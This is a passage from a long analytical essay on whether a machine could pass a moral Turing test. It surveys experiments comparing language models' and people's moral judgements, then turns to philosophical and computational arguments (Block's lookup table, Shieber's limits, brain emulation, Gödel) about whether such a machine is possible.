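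By contrast, Temtsin and colleagues' amateur judges in New Zealand almost always caught GPT-4-Turbo. Extra time cannot be the whole explanation, because the Finnish games also had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The New Zealand model was older and had a different prompt, and either could explain the different results.

### Why a general pass does not settle the moral case

A judge in a general Turing test may ask about anything, including morality, so a demanding enough general test would make a separate moral test unnecessary. The actual tests were much less demanding. Judges had a few minutes or a handful of questions, and mostly asked about things other than morality. Segersven and Henttonen sorted the Finnish judges' strategies into five kinds, which covered language, personal life, physical surroundings, technical tricks and consistency. Moral judgement was not a separate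 kind.

An average over all topics can hide a weakness in one of them. Suppose that one judge in ten asks a moral question and that these judges identify the machine 80 per cent of the time, while the rest are guessing. The overall rate is then

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 50% = 53%.

Most experiments would be too small to distinguish this result from 50 per cent, yet the machine would fail a moral test badly. Segersven and Henttonen describe a similar case in a test among rock climbers, where a language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

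The personas may also suit small talk better than moral questioning. A shy student who answers in half a sentence is believable for five minutes. An evasive answer becomes less believable each time if a judge asks whether you would keep your aunt's piano, why, and whether it matters that the cleaner has already cleared a space for it. ChatGPT's Finnish instructions allowed it to answer evasively, which would be harder to keep up under this kind of questioning.

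The results of general Turing tests weaken one reason for expecting a machine to fail a moral one. Judges recognised GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 largely by their formal, balanced and unemotional manner, which a persona prompt is designed to remove. The GPT-4.5 results suggest that such prompts work, at least in casual conversation. A rigorous moral test would have to show whether anything distinctive remained in the machine's moral reactions without that manner.

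### Whether any known machine has passed

| Experiment | Machine | Subject | Live questions | Instructions to seem human | Judges right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharoni and Fernandes | GPT-4 | Wrongdoing and bad manners | No | No | 71% |
| Garcia and colleagues | Two GPT-3.5 models | Dilemmas and everyday choices | No | Only in rewritten answers | 64% and 71%; under 60% when rewritten |
| Howe and colleagues | GPT-4 | Advice columns | No | No | 54%; 49% with equal length |
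| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 | Anything | Yes | Yes, in the persona condition | 27%; 64% without persona |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | Anything | Yes | Yes | 17 of 36 games |

No machine in the table has passed a rigorous moral Turing test, and the claim that no known machine has passed one still stands, largely because none of these experiments was rigorous enough to count. Some tested moral answers without live questioning, while others used live questioning but did not focus on morality. None used close to a hundred exchanges per judgement, or judges who had already shown that they could spot a current machine. The experiments also tested only what the humans and machines said, not what they would do.

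These results do not show that the strongest current systems would fail. The newest model whose moral answers these judges tried to identify was GPT-4, which dates from March 2023. Garcia and colleagues, who collected their judgements in 2024, call their results a snapshot of one generation of models and say that others should repeat the test on newer ones. A more recent model with a good persona prompt could probably match the advice-column result in a test with one answer per judge. It is much harder to estimate how such a model would do against a trained judge who could ask follow-up questions for an hour, since no test in the table resembles that one.

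Most of the equipment needed to test whether a machine could pass already exists. Segersven and Henttonen's publicly available platform puts a human and a machine in front of a live questioner. An experimenter would need to supply new moral cases, train the judges, and pay both the judges and the human players for success. The main expense would be running enough games, since an equivalence test needs hundreds of independent judgements and the Finnish experiment had 36.

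## How machine moral judgements differ from human ones

Once a persona prompt has removed a machine's formal manner, a trained judge has to look for clues in its verdicts and reasons.

Machine moral judgements can look much like human ones. In *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (2023), Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychology studies, ranging from yelling at a server to harming another person. Its ratings had a correlation of .95 with people's average ratings. A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and its maximum is 1.

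### What a correlation leaves out

Such a figure can hide a lot. In an invented example, people and a machine rate five acts from −4 (very wrong) to +4 (very good).

| Act | People's average | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a flatmate's diary | −3.0 | −3.4 |
| Jumps the queue at the post office | −2.0 | −2.2 |
| Turns down a dinner invitation | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Holds the lift for a stranger | 1.0 | 2.4 |
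| Drives a colleague home in the rain | 2.0 | 3.8 |

The machine's moral ratings have a correlation of .998 with people's, but their average is about three-quarters of a point higher and they span 7.2 points rather than 5. The machine also rates turning down dinner as a good deed. The correlation doesn't reflect these differences because its calculation first puts both sets of ratings on the same average and spread.

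Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared ratings of 60 situations by text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o with the average ratings of 940 people, as summarised in Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts too high and bad acts too low, and they used little of the scale.

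A developer could correct much of this. In the invented example, subtracting 0.95 from each machine rating and dividing by 1.47 brings all five within 0.2 of the human ratings. But the pattern doesn't seem to be disappearing without such correction. In a 2026 experiment on whistleblowing, described below, each of five models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, gave the top mark to all three questions about duty in at least 45 per cent of its responses.

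A judge would need many cases to notice that a machine's verdicts lean away from the human average, because individual people differ widely from it too. A machine that always gave the average verdict would also be noticeable over many cases, because it would be more typical than any actual person.

### When a small change alters the meaning

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that GPT-3.5 had done well because its training text often contained wording like that of the scenarios. They changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by altering a few words, sometimes a single letter. In one, a man cut off a local elder's beard "to shave him" instead of "to shame him". They had 374 Americans rate either the originals or the new versions from −4 to +4, and told both people and models that strange wording was not a mistake.

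OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 70b, and Centaur rated both versions. Centaur is a copy of Llama that other researchers had trained further on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. The first three columns of figures are correlations, and the last is the average distance, in points, that a rating moved after the rewording.

| | Original with reworded | With people, originals | With people, reworded | Average shift |
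|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | .54 | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | .89 | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | .80 | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .83 | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |

The .95 correlation between human and machine ratings held up on the original wording but broke down on the new wording. People rated someone campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners 2.6 and someone campaigning to release rightfully convicted ones −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini rated them 3.86 and 3.81. It also still condemned the man who shaved the elder, rating him −3.82.

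The result is less clear for Llama and Centaur. Their correlations between the two versions did not differ significantly from people's after correction for multiple tests, but a further analysis found that rewording affected their ratings differently from people's.

Schröder and colleagues blame the training objective. They argue that a language model learns from sequences of words, so it should generalise to similar sequences and not to similar meanings. That can't be the whole explanation, because all four models learned from sequences of words, yet Centaur's ratings moved three times as far as GPT-4o-mini's. Lack of human data is not an obvious cause either, since Centaur was trained on ten million extra human responses and its results were still close to Llama's. The prompt may have contributed, because it included some examples and called for numbers without telling the models to reason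 about the case.

None of the four was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and the strongest current systems are far better at reading than GPT-4o-mini. Newer models have probably narrowed this gap more than any other, but someone would have to rerun the experiment to know. Once the machine has given its view on your aunt's piano, a judge can easily test for this by retelling the story with one word changed, so that the aunt had promised to *lend* the cleaner the piano.

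### When a change should make no difference

Models also change their answers when nothing morally relevant has changed. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices were highly sensitive to details as small as labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about language models' moral preferences could not be upheld.

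Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found differences between models and people that would show up in conversation. They gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several models, which either advised on the decision or stood in for a participant. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When costs and benefits conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more than people did, a preference psychologists call omission bias.

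A second experiment, with 490 people, found the omission bias again. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when rephrasing the question made "no" mean the opposite action. For example, if a judge asks, "Should you tell your friend that her husband is having an affair?" and later, "Should you keep it from her?", a model with this bias may say no to both. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted in more realistic dilemmas, where people showed neither.

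Contradicting itself would hurt a model in a live test, but this flaw looks removable. GPT-4o didn't show the bias towards "no", so language models don't inevitably have it, and a designer could have the model check each reply against its earlier ones. The altruism may be harder to remove. Developers want an assistant to recommend the generous course, and a model that has learned to do so would have to unlearn it to pass for a person who wouldn't.

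### What people suspect of each other

A moral judgement of an act usually comes with a view of why the person did it. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) tested whether models that agree with people about an act also agree with them about the motive. In the scenario, Dr Schmitt bills a health insurer for treatment that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, a regulator or a national newspaper.

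Two human samples, of 125 and 742 people, had already rated Dr Bauer's character and motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher asked five models the same questions, with prompts telling them to answer as a German member of the public of a given age and gender. The models' average character ratings for the four versions correlated at .90 to .95 with those of the smaller sample. However, each correlation uses only four averages, which is very few, and Llama 3.1 8B scored .92 even though it rated silence and going to the newspaper almost identically.

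The ratings of motives showed a different pattern. The table shows how much each rating changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud in any way instead of keeping quiet, again for the smaller sample.

| Rating of Dr Bauer | People | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
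| Acted from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanted to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People judged a doctor who reported the fraud to have a better character, but they also thought it more likely that the doctor was hostile to Schmitt, and no more likely that the doctor wanted to help anyone. The models took reporting as a sign of kindness. In four of the five models, a hostile motive also lowered judgements of the doctor's character less than it did in people.

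Rescaling or shifting the ratings would not fix this, because people and models disagree about which motives go with the act. Missing data is an unlikely cause, since people often question each other's motives online. Wu and Dreher list training data, later training, the prompt and the use of the scale as possible causes and say that their results can't separate them. The prompt asked for an ordinary person's honest impression, so that instruction alone is not enough to make the models' ratings match people's.

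The newer models showed no sign of being closer to people. On the wish to help others, gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model released in 2025, was further from people than the older GPT-4o, and all five models were off by a similar amount overall. But the evidence covers only one scenario, and the prompts specified only age, gender, nationality and whether the person was a student. A model given a persona with a grudge against informers might do much better. For now, "Why do you think she did it?" looks like one of the best questions a judge could ask.

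### Facts buried in a story

Most test scenarios come with the morally relevant details already picked out. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' moral competence and found only one in which the model had to pick out these details itself from a raw stream of information, an ability they call moral sensitivity.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral judgements of models and people in two experiments, each using a different set of twelve cases. Models and people listed the morally relevant features of each case, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 assessors per experiment then compared the answers in pairs. With cases from published research, none of the six models did significantly worse than the non-experts on any task, and four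 did better at identifying the relevant features. GPT-4o's score implies that it would beat the human answer about 58 per cent of the time.

The other twelve cases were new, with loaded words removed and the relevant facts mixed in among irrelevant ones. On these cases, no model was better than the non-experts at identifying the relevant facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than the non-experts, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well. Claude's implied win rate fell from about 53 to about 41 per cent.

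Clutter may not explain the models' weaker results on the new cases. The models' training data could have included the published cases but not the new ones, so they may have lost the benefit of familiarity. The second experiment also used human answers from different people and mostly different assessors. Professional philosophers, whom Kilov and colleagues added to that experiment, did no better than anyone else, so the assessors may not have been able to recognise good moral analysis.

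Whatever the cause, not all language models have this problem, since three of the six did about as well as people, and all six are now old. An imitator also has a slightly different task from a good adviser. People miss buried facts too, so an imitator needs to notice roughly what they notice. If most people overlook a remark that the aunt had started new medication the week she gave the piano away, a machine that focuses on it gives the judge a clue that it isn't human.

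### Whether models reason badly or just unusually

Two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about how well models reason morally. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) is the optimistic one. Lazar also worked on the moral-sensitivity experiments. The paper re-examines MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points a good answer should cover. The models' answers had earned only about 60 to 75 per cent of the marks.

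Zhu and Lazar objected that the models and the philosophers had done different tasks. When they asked models to write the lists of criteria instead, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured between 84 and 89 per cent of the content of the philosophers' lists. They also argued that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. After GPT-5.4 rewrote 44 per cent of the criteria in more general terms and another model checked them, the average score for the original answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

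The list-writing result is persuasive evidence that the models know the relevant considerations. The rewriting result is weaker evidence, because almost any answer will score higher against more general criteria. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, rose to 89.0 on the revised test, close behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have enough moral knowledge to do well, but the test may instead have become so easy that it no longer separates good reasoning from passable reasoning.

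In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) take the pessimistic side. They sorted more than 600 answers from 13 models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People reason from punishment and self-interest at the lowest stages, from social expectations and rules in the middle, and from abstract principles at the top. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86 per cent of the models' answers, whereas about 20 per cent of adults are at those stages. About half of adults are at stage 4, which concerns rules and social order.

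The models' average stage of moral reasoning hardly varied between dilemmas, and some models gave high-minded justifications for choices that fitted a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues call the overall pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models to talk like mature moral thinkers without the reasoning that normally underlies such talk.

They concede that behaviour alone can't prove this. They also used language models to score the answers, and those models may give too much credit for lofty vocabulary. A stage is also a coarse measure, because two answers can both appeal to abstract principles while saying quite different things about a stolen drug and a broken promise. A steady stage therefore doesn't show that a model ignored the details of the case.

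The two papers disagree about what lies behind the models' answers but largely agree about the answers themselves, which are all a judge in a moral Turing test has to go by. Zhu and Lazar found more than twice as many points unique to the models' lists as points unique to the philosophers'. The models were especially likely to frame issues in a balanced way and to separate fact from assumption. Someone who answers a question about a piano by covering every consideration in detached, principled terms may be reasoning very well but doesn't sound like most people.

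Newer models may be getting worse at resembling the typical adult. In Kasat and colleagues' sample, larger models tended to score at higher stages, which took them further from the typical adult's score. Prompting made no significant difference, but the only role the study assigned was that of a moral philosopher, so asking a model to answer like an ordinary person might still help.

### Trained to help

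The models were more generous than people, more charitable about motives and more principled in their reasons. Several of these differences are roughly what one would expect from the way developers build models. A model first learns to predict text by all sorts of people, including spiteful and lazy ones. Developers then train it to give answers that human raters approve of, and raters seldom reward spite. Developers have not trained ordinary assistants to react as a typical person would, so if one did, it would be partly luck.

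This explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. As a partial check, Kasat and colleagues cite Qwen3-30B Coder, a model trained for programming, which they say had less training in moral talk and scored at lower stages. It did use a sparser moral vocabulary, but its average stage was 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general model of about the same size. A better check would compare the same model before and after the training that makes it helpful.

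If the explanation is right, a persona prompt has to counteract much of what the model has learned. Personas with little detail seem to have little effect. In the whistleblower experiment, a difference of almost 16 years in the persona's age changed the models' ratings by at most 0.22 points. Schröder and colleagues mention a study in which simulated users of recommendation systems became accurate only when the prompt contained a lot of information about the person. Missing data would be an obstacle for populations that have left little text behind, such as older people in places where few write online, because even a long prompt may have too little to draw on.

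A developer who wanted a model to pass a moral Turing test would probably do better to change its training, rewarding it when judges mistake it for a particular person rather than when they approve of its advice. Of the models in these experiments, Centaur's training comes closest to this, but it was further trained on people's responses in psychology experiments, not on conversations with a suspicious questioner.

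## The argument that a passing machine is possible

Better training may bring language models closer to people, but the argument that some machine could get close enough to pass doesn't depend on any particular model. It has four premises.

1. A test of bounded length has only finitely many possible conversations.
2. Human replies in those conversations follow a definite probability distribution, and a program can approximate any finite distribution.
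3. Some program that does this fits in a physical machine.
4. People can find such a program.

The first two premises establish that a passing machine is logically possible. The third establishes that it is physically possible, and the fourth is about whether anyone could build one.

### Finitely many conversations

A judge can type only a limited amount in an hour, so the number of possible message sequences is finite, though enormous. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, considers messages of up to 500 characters. With 95 characters on the keyboard, including the space, there are about 7 × 10^988 messages of full length, and nearly 10^98,900 sequences of a hundred such messages.

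Timing could invalidate the count of possible conversations, because a judge might type "Mary had a little lamb" slowly, type it again quickly, and ask which was which. McDermott solves this by delivering each of the judge's messages in one piece. The machine's replies can still include delays, so that it takes longer to answer a hard sum than an easy one.

One objection is that a test with no maximum length would have infinitely many possible conversations. The philosopher Ned Block replied that people can't go on forever either, and that few could pass a test lasting ninety years. A rigorous moral test needs about a hundred exchanges, so the testers can set a limit.

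### A table with every answer

The lookup table comes from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines programmers who list every conversation someone could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies make sense. To make the replies convincing, the programmers give them a single personality, such as that of Block's Aunt Bertha.

The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and prints the next line. Block also describes a smaller version, a branching tree with one stored reply for each sequence of remarks the judge might have made so far. If the judge asks three questions and has ten to choose from each time, the tree needs 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 replies.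 Each further question multiplies the number of branches by ten.

This machine can handle follow-up questions. If the judge asks about your aunt's piano and then adds that the cleaner plans to sell it, the machine moves to the branch for those two remarks and prints what Bertha would have said, without reasoning about pianos or promises. Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and used it to argue against the idea that anything that passes a Turing test must be intelligent. The argument that a passing machine is possible needs only Block's assumption that the machine would pass.

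McDermott points out that if the table held only one fixed reply per branch, judges who compared notes might realise that the same table was behind every conversation. The programmers could fix this by storing several replies at each point, each with the probability that a member of the chosen population would give it. The machine would stay in character because the probabilities depend on the whole conversation so far. Once it had answered like a retired nurse, its later replies would be those of people who had answered that way.

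The probabilities don't have to be exact. Suppose that at every point the machine's chance of giving any reply, or any set of replies, is within δ of the human chance. If a judge puts n questions to each party, the judge's accuracy is then at most

½ + nδ.

At worst, the errors add up, and no judge can extract more evidence than the replies contain. To keep the judge's accuracy below 55 per cent over 100 questions, δ must be below 0.0005. The programmers can achieve this by storing the probabilities to enough decimal places.

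People must have some settled tendencies in how they respond, or a judge would have nothing to recognise. This is a reply to anyone who doubts that there is any fact about what people would say in a conversation that never takes place.

### Why the table does not fit

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber found that such a table could handle less than a minute of conversation if it had to exist in the actual universe.

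The table needs at least one entry for each plausible text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives (10^4)^30 = 10^120 strings of thirty words, but most of these are gibberish. To count only ordinary English, Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, uses Claude Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character, because a reader can guess much of each word from what came before. On that estimate, there are about 2^400, or roughly 10^120, plausible texts of 400 characters, or about eighty words.

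The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculates that the universe can hold at most 10^90 bits, or about 10^120 if gravity's contribution is included. Shieber's most generous estimate puts one bit in every cube of space 10^-35 metres wide, the smallest scale at which present physics makes sense. That gives 10^184 bits, which Shieber rounds up to 10^200. The table below shows the point at which the lookup table outgrows each capacity, assuming one bit per character, five characters per word and 200 words per minute.

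| Assumed capacity of the universe | Characters | Words | Speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^90 bits | 299 | 60 | 18 seconds |
| 10^120 bits | 399 | 80 | 24 seconds |
| 10^200 bits | 664 | 133 | 40 seconds |
| 10^1200 bits | 3,986 | 797 | 4 minutes |

Shieber's published limit is about 670 characters, or 140 words. The result depends little on the physics, since a universe with 10^1000 times the capacity would allow only about three more minutes of conversation (last row).

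In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber refined the limit to 36.6 seconds and then allowed for the speed of light. Because a question must reach the furthest part of the table and the answer must return before the test ends, the limit falls to 26.9 seconds. Work in quantum gravity also suggests that the information a region of space can hold depends on its surface area, not its volume, which lowers the limit to 18 seconds.

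Storing only some of the possible conversations would save space, but Shieber shows that this would fail if the judges chose their questions at random from everything they could ask. A machine that could handle no more than half of all possible conversations would have less than a 1 in 500 chance of handling more than three-quarters of a random hundred. Real judges don't choose at random, and in a moral test they would mostly ask about morality, but narrowing the subject helps little. Even if it halved the information in each character, the table would exceed 10^120 bits at 800 characters instead of 400, and a hundred exchanges would be far longer than that.

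Block anticipated this problem and replied that he needed the table only to be logically possible. That is a fair defence of his own argument, but it doesn't help someone who wants a physical machine. He also suggested that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, in which case a table the size of a head could hold any amount of information. Shieber answers that the surface-area limit applies however finely matter divides.

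More practically, Block suggested shrinking the table. The test could use Basic English, which has only 850 words, but that still allows about 10^120 strings of 41 words. The programmers could also use tricks to avoid duplication. McDermott gives the example of a judge who says, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that." A pure table needs separate branches for Pradeep, Fred and every other name, whereas an ordinary program stores the name in one place and uses a single branch. McDermott objects that programmers who used enough of these tricks would be doing artificial intelligence research rather than building a table.

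That objection also suggests a way around Shieber's limit, which applies only to machines that memorise their answers. A table of the sums of every pair of ten-digit numbers would need about 10^20 entries, while the method children learn for adding them fits on a page. A machine could pass if there were a similarly compact method for producing human moral reactions.

### The brain as an existence proof

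The human brain contains such a method. The brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and produces moral reactions to cases the person has never met. LaChat, in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (1986), cites an estimate that it can store 10^13 bits. Even if the true figure is a million times higher, it is tiny compared with the 10^120 entries that a table would need for eighty words.

The brain shows that a physical object of modest size can produce these reactions. To conclude that a computer can, the argument needs the further premise that a computer can calculate what a brain does closely enough to fool the judge.

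The philosopher David Chalmers defends a premise of this kind in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would amount to artificial intelligence. He uses "emulate" to mean simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to roughly reproduce its patterns of behaviour. Engineers would map the neurons and their connections, write equations for how each neuron responds to its neighbours, and have a computer solve them in tiny time steps. The emulation would receive the judge's words as signals from simulated eyes and reply by moving simulated fingers.

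Block had described almost the same device in 1981. He noted that the table's size grows exponentially with the length of the test, whereas a simulation can run for an hour or a decade on the same apparatus because it keeps solving the same equations.

The size of a brain simulation depends on how much detail it needs. The brain has up to about 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons communicate. At 100 bits each, they would take 10^17 bits, or about 12 petabytes, which a large data centre can store. Tracking each of the brain's roughly 10^26 atoms at 100 bits each would take 10^28 bits. No engineer could build that today, but it is far below Lloyd's limit. A full quantum description would be much larger on an ordinary computer, although a quantum computer could avoid most of the growth. LaChat quotes Douglas Hofstadter's remark that it is "completely unclear" how detailed the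 copy must be, and that is still a reasonable summary.

Moral conversation probably doesn't depend on the finest details of the brain. Brains are noisy, and people asked the same question twice often answer differently. An emulation that started as a perfect copy would soon drift from the original person, much as a weather forecast drifts from the actual weather. But a judge can't object to a reply merely because the original person would have said something else that day. The emulation only has to give the kinds of replies a person gives, about as often as a person gives them.

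LaChat reached a similar conclusion after teaching a course on minds and machines with a mathematician. At first most of the students flatly denied that a machine could have human intelligence. He found that their denial rested on dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the brain. LaChat saw no evidence for dualism, since nobody has observed thought without a brain. The students later retreated to the claim that nobody would ever manage to build such a machine. LaChat shared some of that doubt. A copy of a person would need that person's memories, hopes and personality, and he wondered whether these could go straight into the hardware or the machine would have to grow up as a child does.

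Rejecting dualism doesn't quite establish the extra premise. Some people accept that the brain is entirely physical but deny that a computer can calculate what the brain does. Others think people could tell that a machine without consciousness was a machine, an objection covered in a later section.

### Lucas and Penrose

The best-known argument that computers can't match the mind comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). It relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Suppose a computer can apply a set of rules for proving mathematical statements, and the rules cover basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, usually called G, that in effect states, "These rules cannot prove G." If the rules are consistent, they can't prove G, so G is true.

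Lucas argued that any computer doing mathematics can prove only what some formal system can prove. A human mathematician can see that the system's Gödel sentence, G, is true, but the computer can't prove it, so the mathematician is not that computer. Since the same reasoning applies to every computer, Lucas concluded that the mind is not a computer. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He inferred that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can calculate, and suggested looking for it in a future theory of quantum gravity.

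The usual reply is that the mathematician has not outdone the computer. Gödel's reasoning shows that if the rules are consistent, G is true, and the computer can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that the rules are consistent. If the rules describe the mathematician's own thinking, they are very complicated, and nobody knows that they are consistent. Turing had made the related point in 1950, eleven years before Lucas's paper, that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of the limits that apply to machines, and that people often give wrong answers themselves.

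Even if Penrose's conclusion were true, it would also not rule out a machine that passes a moral Turing test. Questions about Gödel sentences would baffle most human contestants, so a judge could not rely on them to identify the machine. And in a test of bounded length, even a process that no computer can calculate in general produces only a finite set of reply probabilities. Some program could approximate these, if only by storing them in a table. Penrose would therefore have to show that every program small enough to build gets human moral conversation noticeably wrong. Gödel's theorem doesn't imply this, because it concerns what a system can prove about all of arithmetic, not how large a program must be to hold a conversation.

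There is also little physical evidence for Penrose's view. Known quantum mechanics doesn't support it, because a computer can calculate the theory's predictions, however slowly, and nobody has found an uncomputable process at work in neurons. If somebody did find one, engineers might be able to build a device that used it, which would still be a machine, though not an ordinary computer.

The premise that a computer can calculate a brain's behaviour closely enough is therefore likely but unproven. It fits everything known about neurons, and the main argument against it has a serious gap. A working emulation of even a simple animal's whole behaviour would be better evidence than any of these arguments.

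### Finding the program

A program can exist without anybody being able to find it. Chess is a finite game, so there is a best way to play it, and mathematicians can prove this without knowing the best opening move. The fourth premise needs more than a proof that a program exists.

The lookup table doesn't help, because whoever filled it in would already have to know what Aunt Bertha would say. McDermott imagines a team of actors working through every conversation she could have, which would take more actors and time than the universe contains.

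Evolution and upbringing produced brains that react as people do, so finding such a mechanism is physically possible. But evolution took billions of years, and a child starts with the brain that evolution produced. Copying an adult brain would avoid the search, but nobody can yet scan one in enough detail.

Language models offer a different route, since their first stage of training is already a search for a program that predicts human text. The essay *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* sets out how to measure progress. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its loss measures how badly it predicts the next one. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because people are not fully predictable. The difference between the two,

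model's loss − unavoidable loss,

is the average evidence that each token of human text gives an ideal judge that a person wrote it and not the model. If the difference is 0.001, the judge needs about 2,300 tokens, or roughly 1,700 words, to reach odds of ten to one, because ln 10 is about 2.3. Training that lowers the loss therefore makes the model harder to detect.

Nobody knows the unavoidable loss exactly, so nobody can say how close a model is to reaching it. A model's average loss over all text could also hide a weakness in moral conversation, and training the model to be a helpful assistant may make it less humanlike. Some researchers claim to have proved that finding a humanlike program from examples of human behaviour is intractable, which is the subject of the next section.

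The philosopher Julia Haas proposed a more deliberate route, based on reinforcement learning, in *Passing the Moral Turing Test*. Her gridworld, in which an agent trades off profit against fairness, draws on experiments in behavioural economics. In one standard experiment, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse a low offer even though refusing costs them money.

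An invented example shows how an agent might learn in such a setting. It has ten coins and can offer one, four or five of them. People accept these offers 20, 95 and 100 per cent of the time. After each round, the agent updates its estimate of what that offer is worth:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate),

where α is a small number that controls how fast it learns. If the reward is simply the coins it keeps, the estimates settle near 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, 6 × 0.95 = 5.7 and 5. The agent learns to offer four coins, which looks fairly decent but comes entirely from the pursuit of profit. Now suppose that the designer subtracts half a point from the reward for every coin of difference between the players' shares. The estimates become 1, 4.75 and 5, and the agent learns to split the money equally. A designer who wanted to imitate people would adjust this penalty until the agent's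 offers matched theirs.

The proposal shows how a designer could turn one moral trade-off into quantities that a program can learn, but not that the method would work for moral life in general. Learning how many coins to offer teaches an agent nothing about whether to keep your aunt's piano, and Haas presents the gridworld as an illustration rather than a system that judges have tested. The approach also relies on her view that the mind works largely by assigning values to things. *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help in designing moral AI*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a seminar she gave, makes the implications for machines conditional on evidence for that view.

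Later researchers did train agents. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) tested whether reinforcement-learning agents would keep helping as helping required a greater sacrifice. Agents whose reward included the welfare of others were less sensitive to the size of the sacrifice than more self-interested agents. This is evidence about conduct, which conversation tests ignore, but the agents acted in a simple simulated world and nobody had to tell them from people.

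### What the argument establishes

If a computer of physically possible size can calculate the behaviour of human brains closely enough, a machine that would pass a rigorous moral Turing test is physically possible. This conclusion applies to a test with a fixed maximum length, a stated population and a stated margin of error. It also extends to conduct, because an emulated brain could control a body as well as a keyboard. Block argued that a robot's senses could deliver information in small discrete steps without noticeably affecting its behaviour, so it could face only finitely many situations in a given time.

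The argument doesn't show when a machine might pass, or that a language model is more likely to pass than any other design. The fourth premise has weaker support than the other three, because the only process known to produce a complete set of human moral reactions is the one that produces people.

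## Objections from the limits of computation

Some writers use results from the theory of computation to argue that a moral machine is impossible, or that nobody could find one. These results concern problems that no program can solve, and problems that programs can solve only in an impractically long time.

### Undecidable and intractable problems

The best-known problem that no program can solve is the halting problem, which goes back to a paper Turing published in 1936. The task is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If a checker could always do this, somebody could write a contrary program that reads another program's text and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. The contrary program would then do the opposite, running for ever if the checker outputs "stops" and stopping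 if it outputs "runs for ever". When the contrary program is given its own text, the checker's output is wrong in either case. No such checker can exist, so computer scientists call the problem undecidable.

The theorem rules out a checker that can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will stop, but it is still possible to be right about a particular program. For example, a program that only counts to ten will obviously stop.

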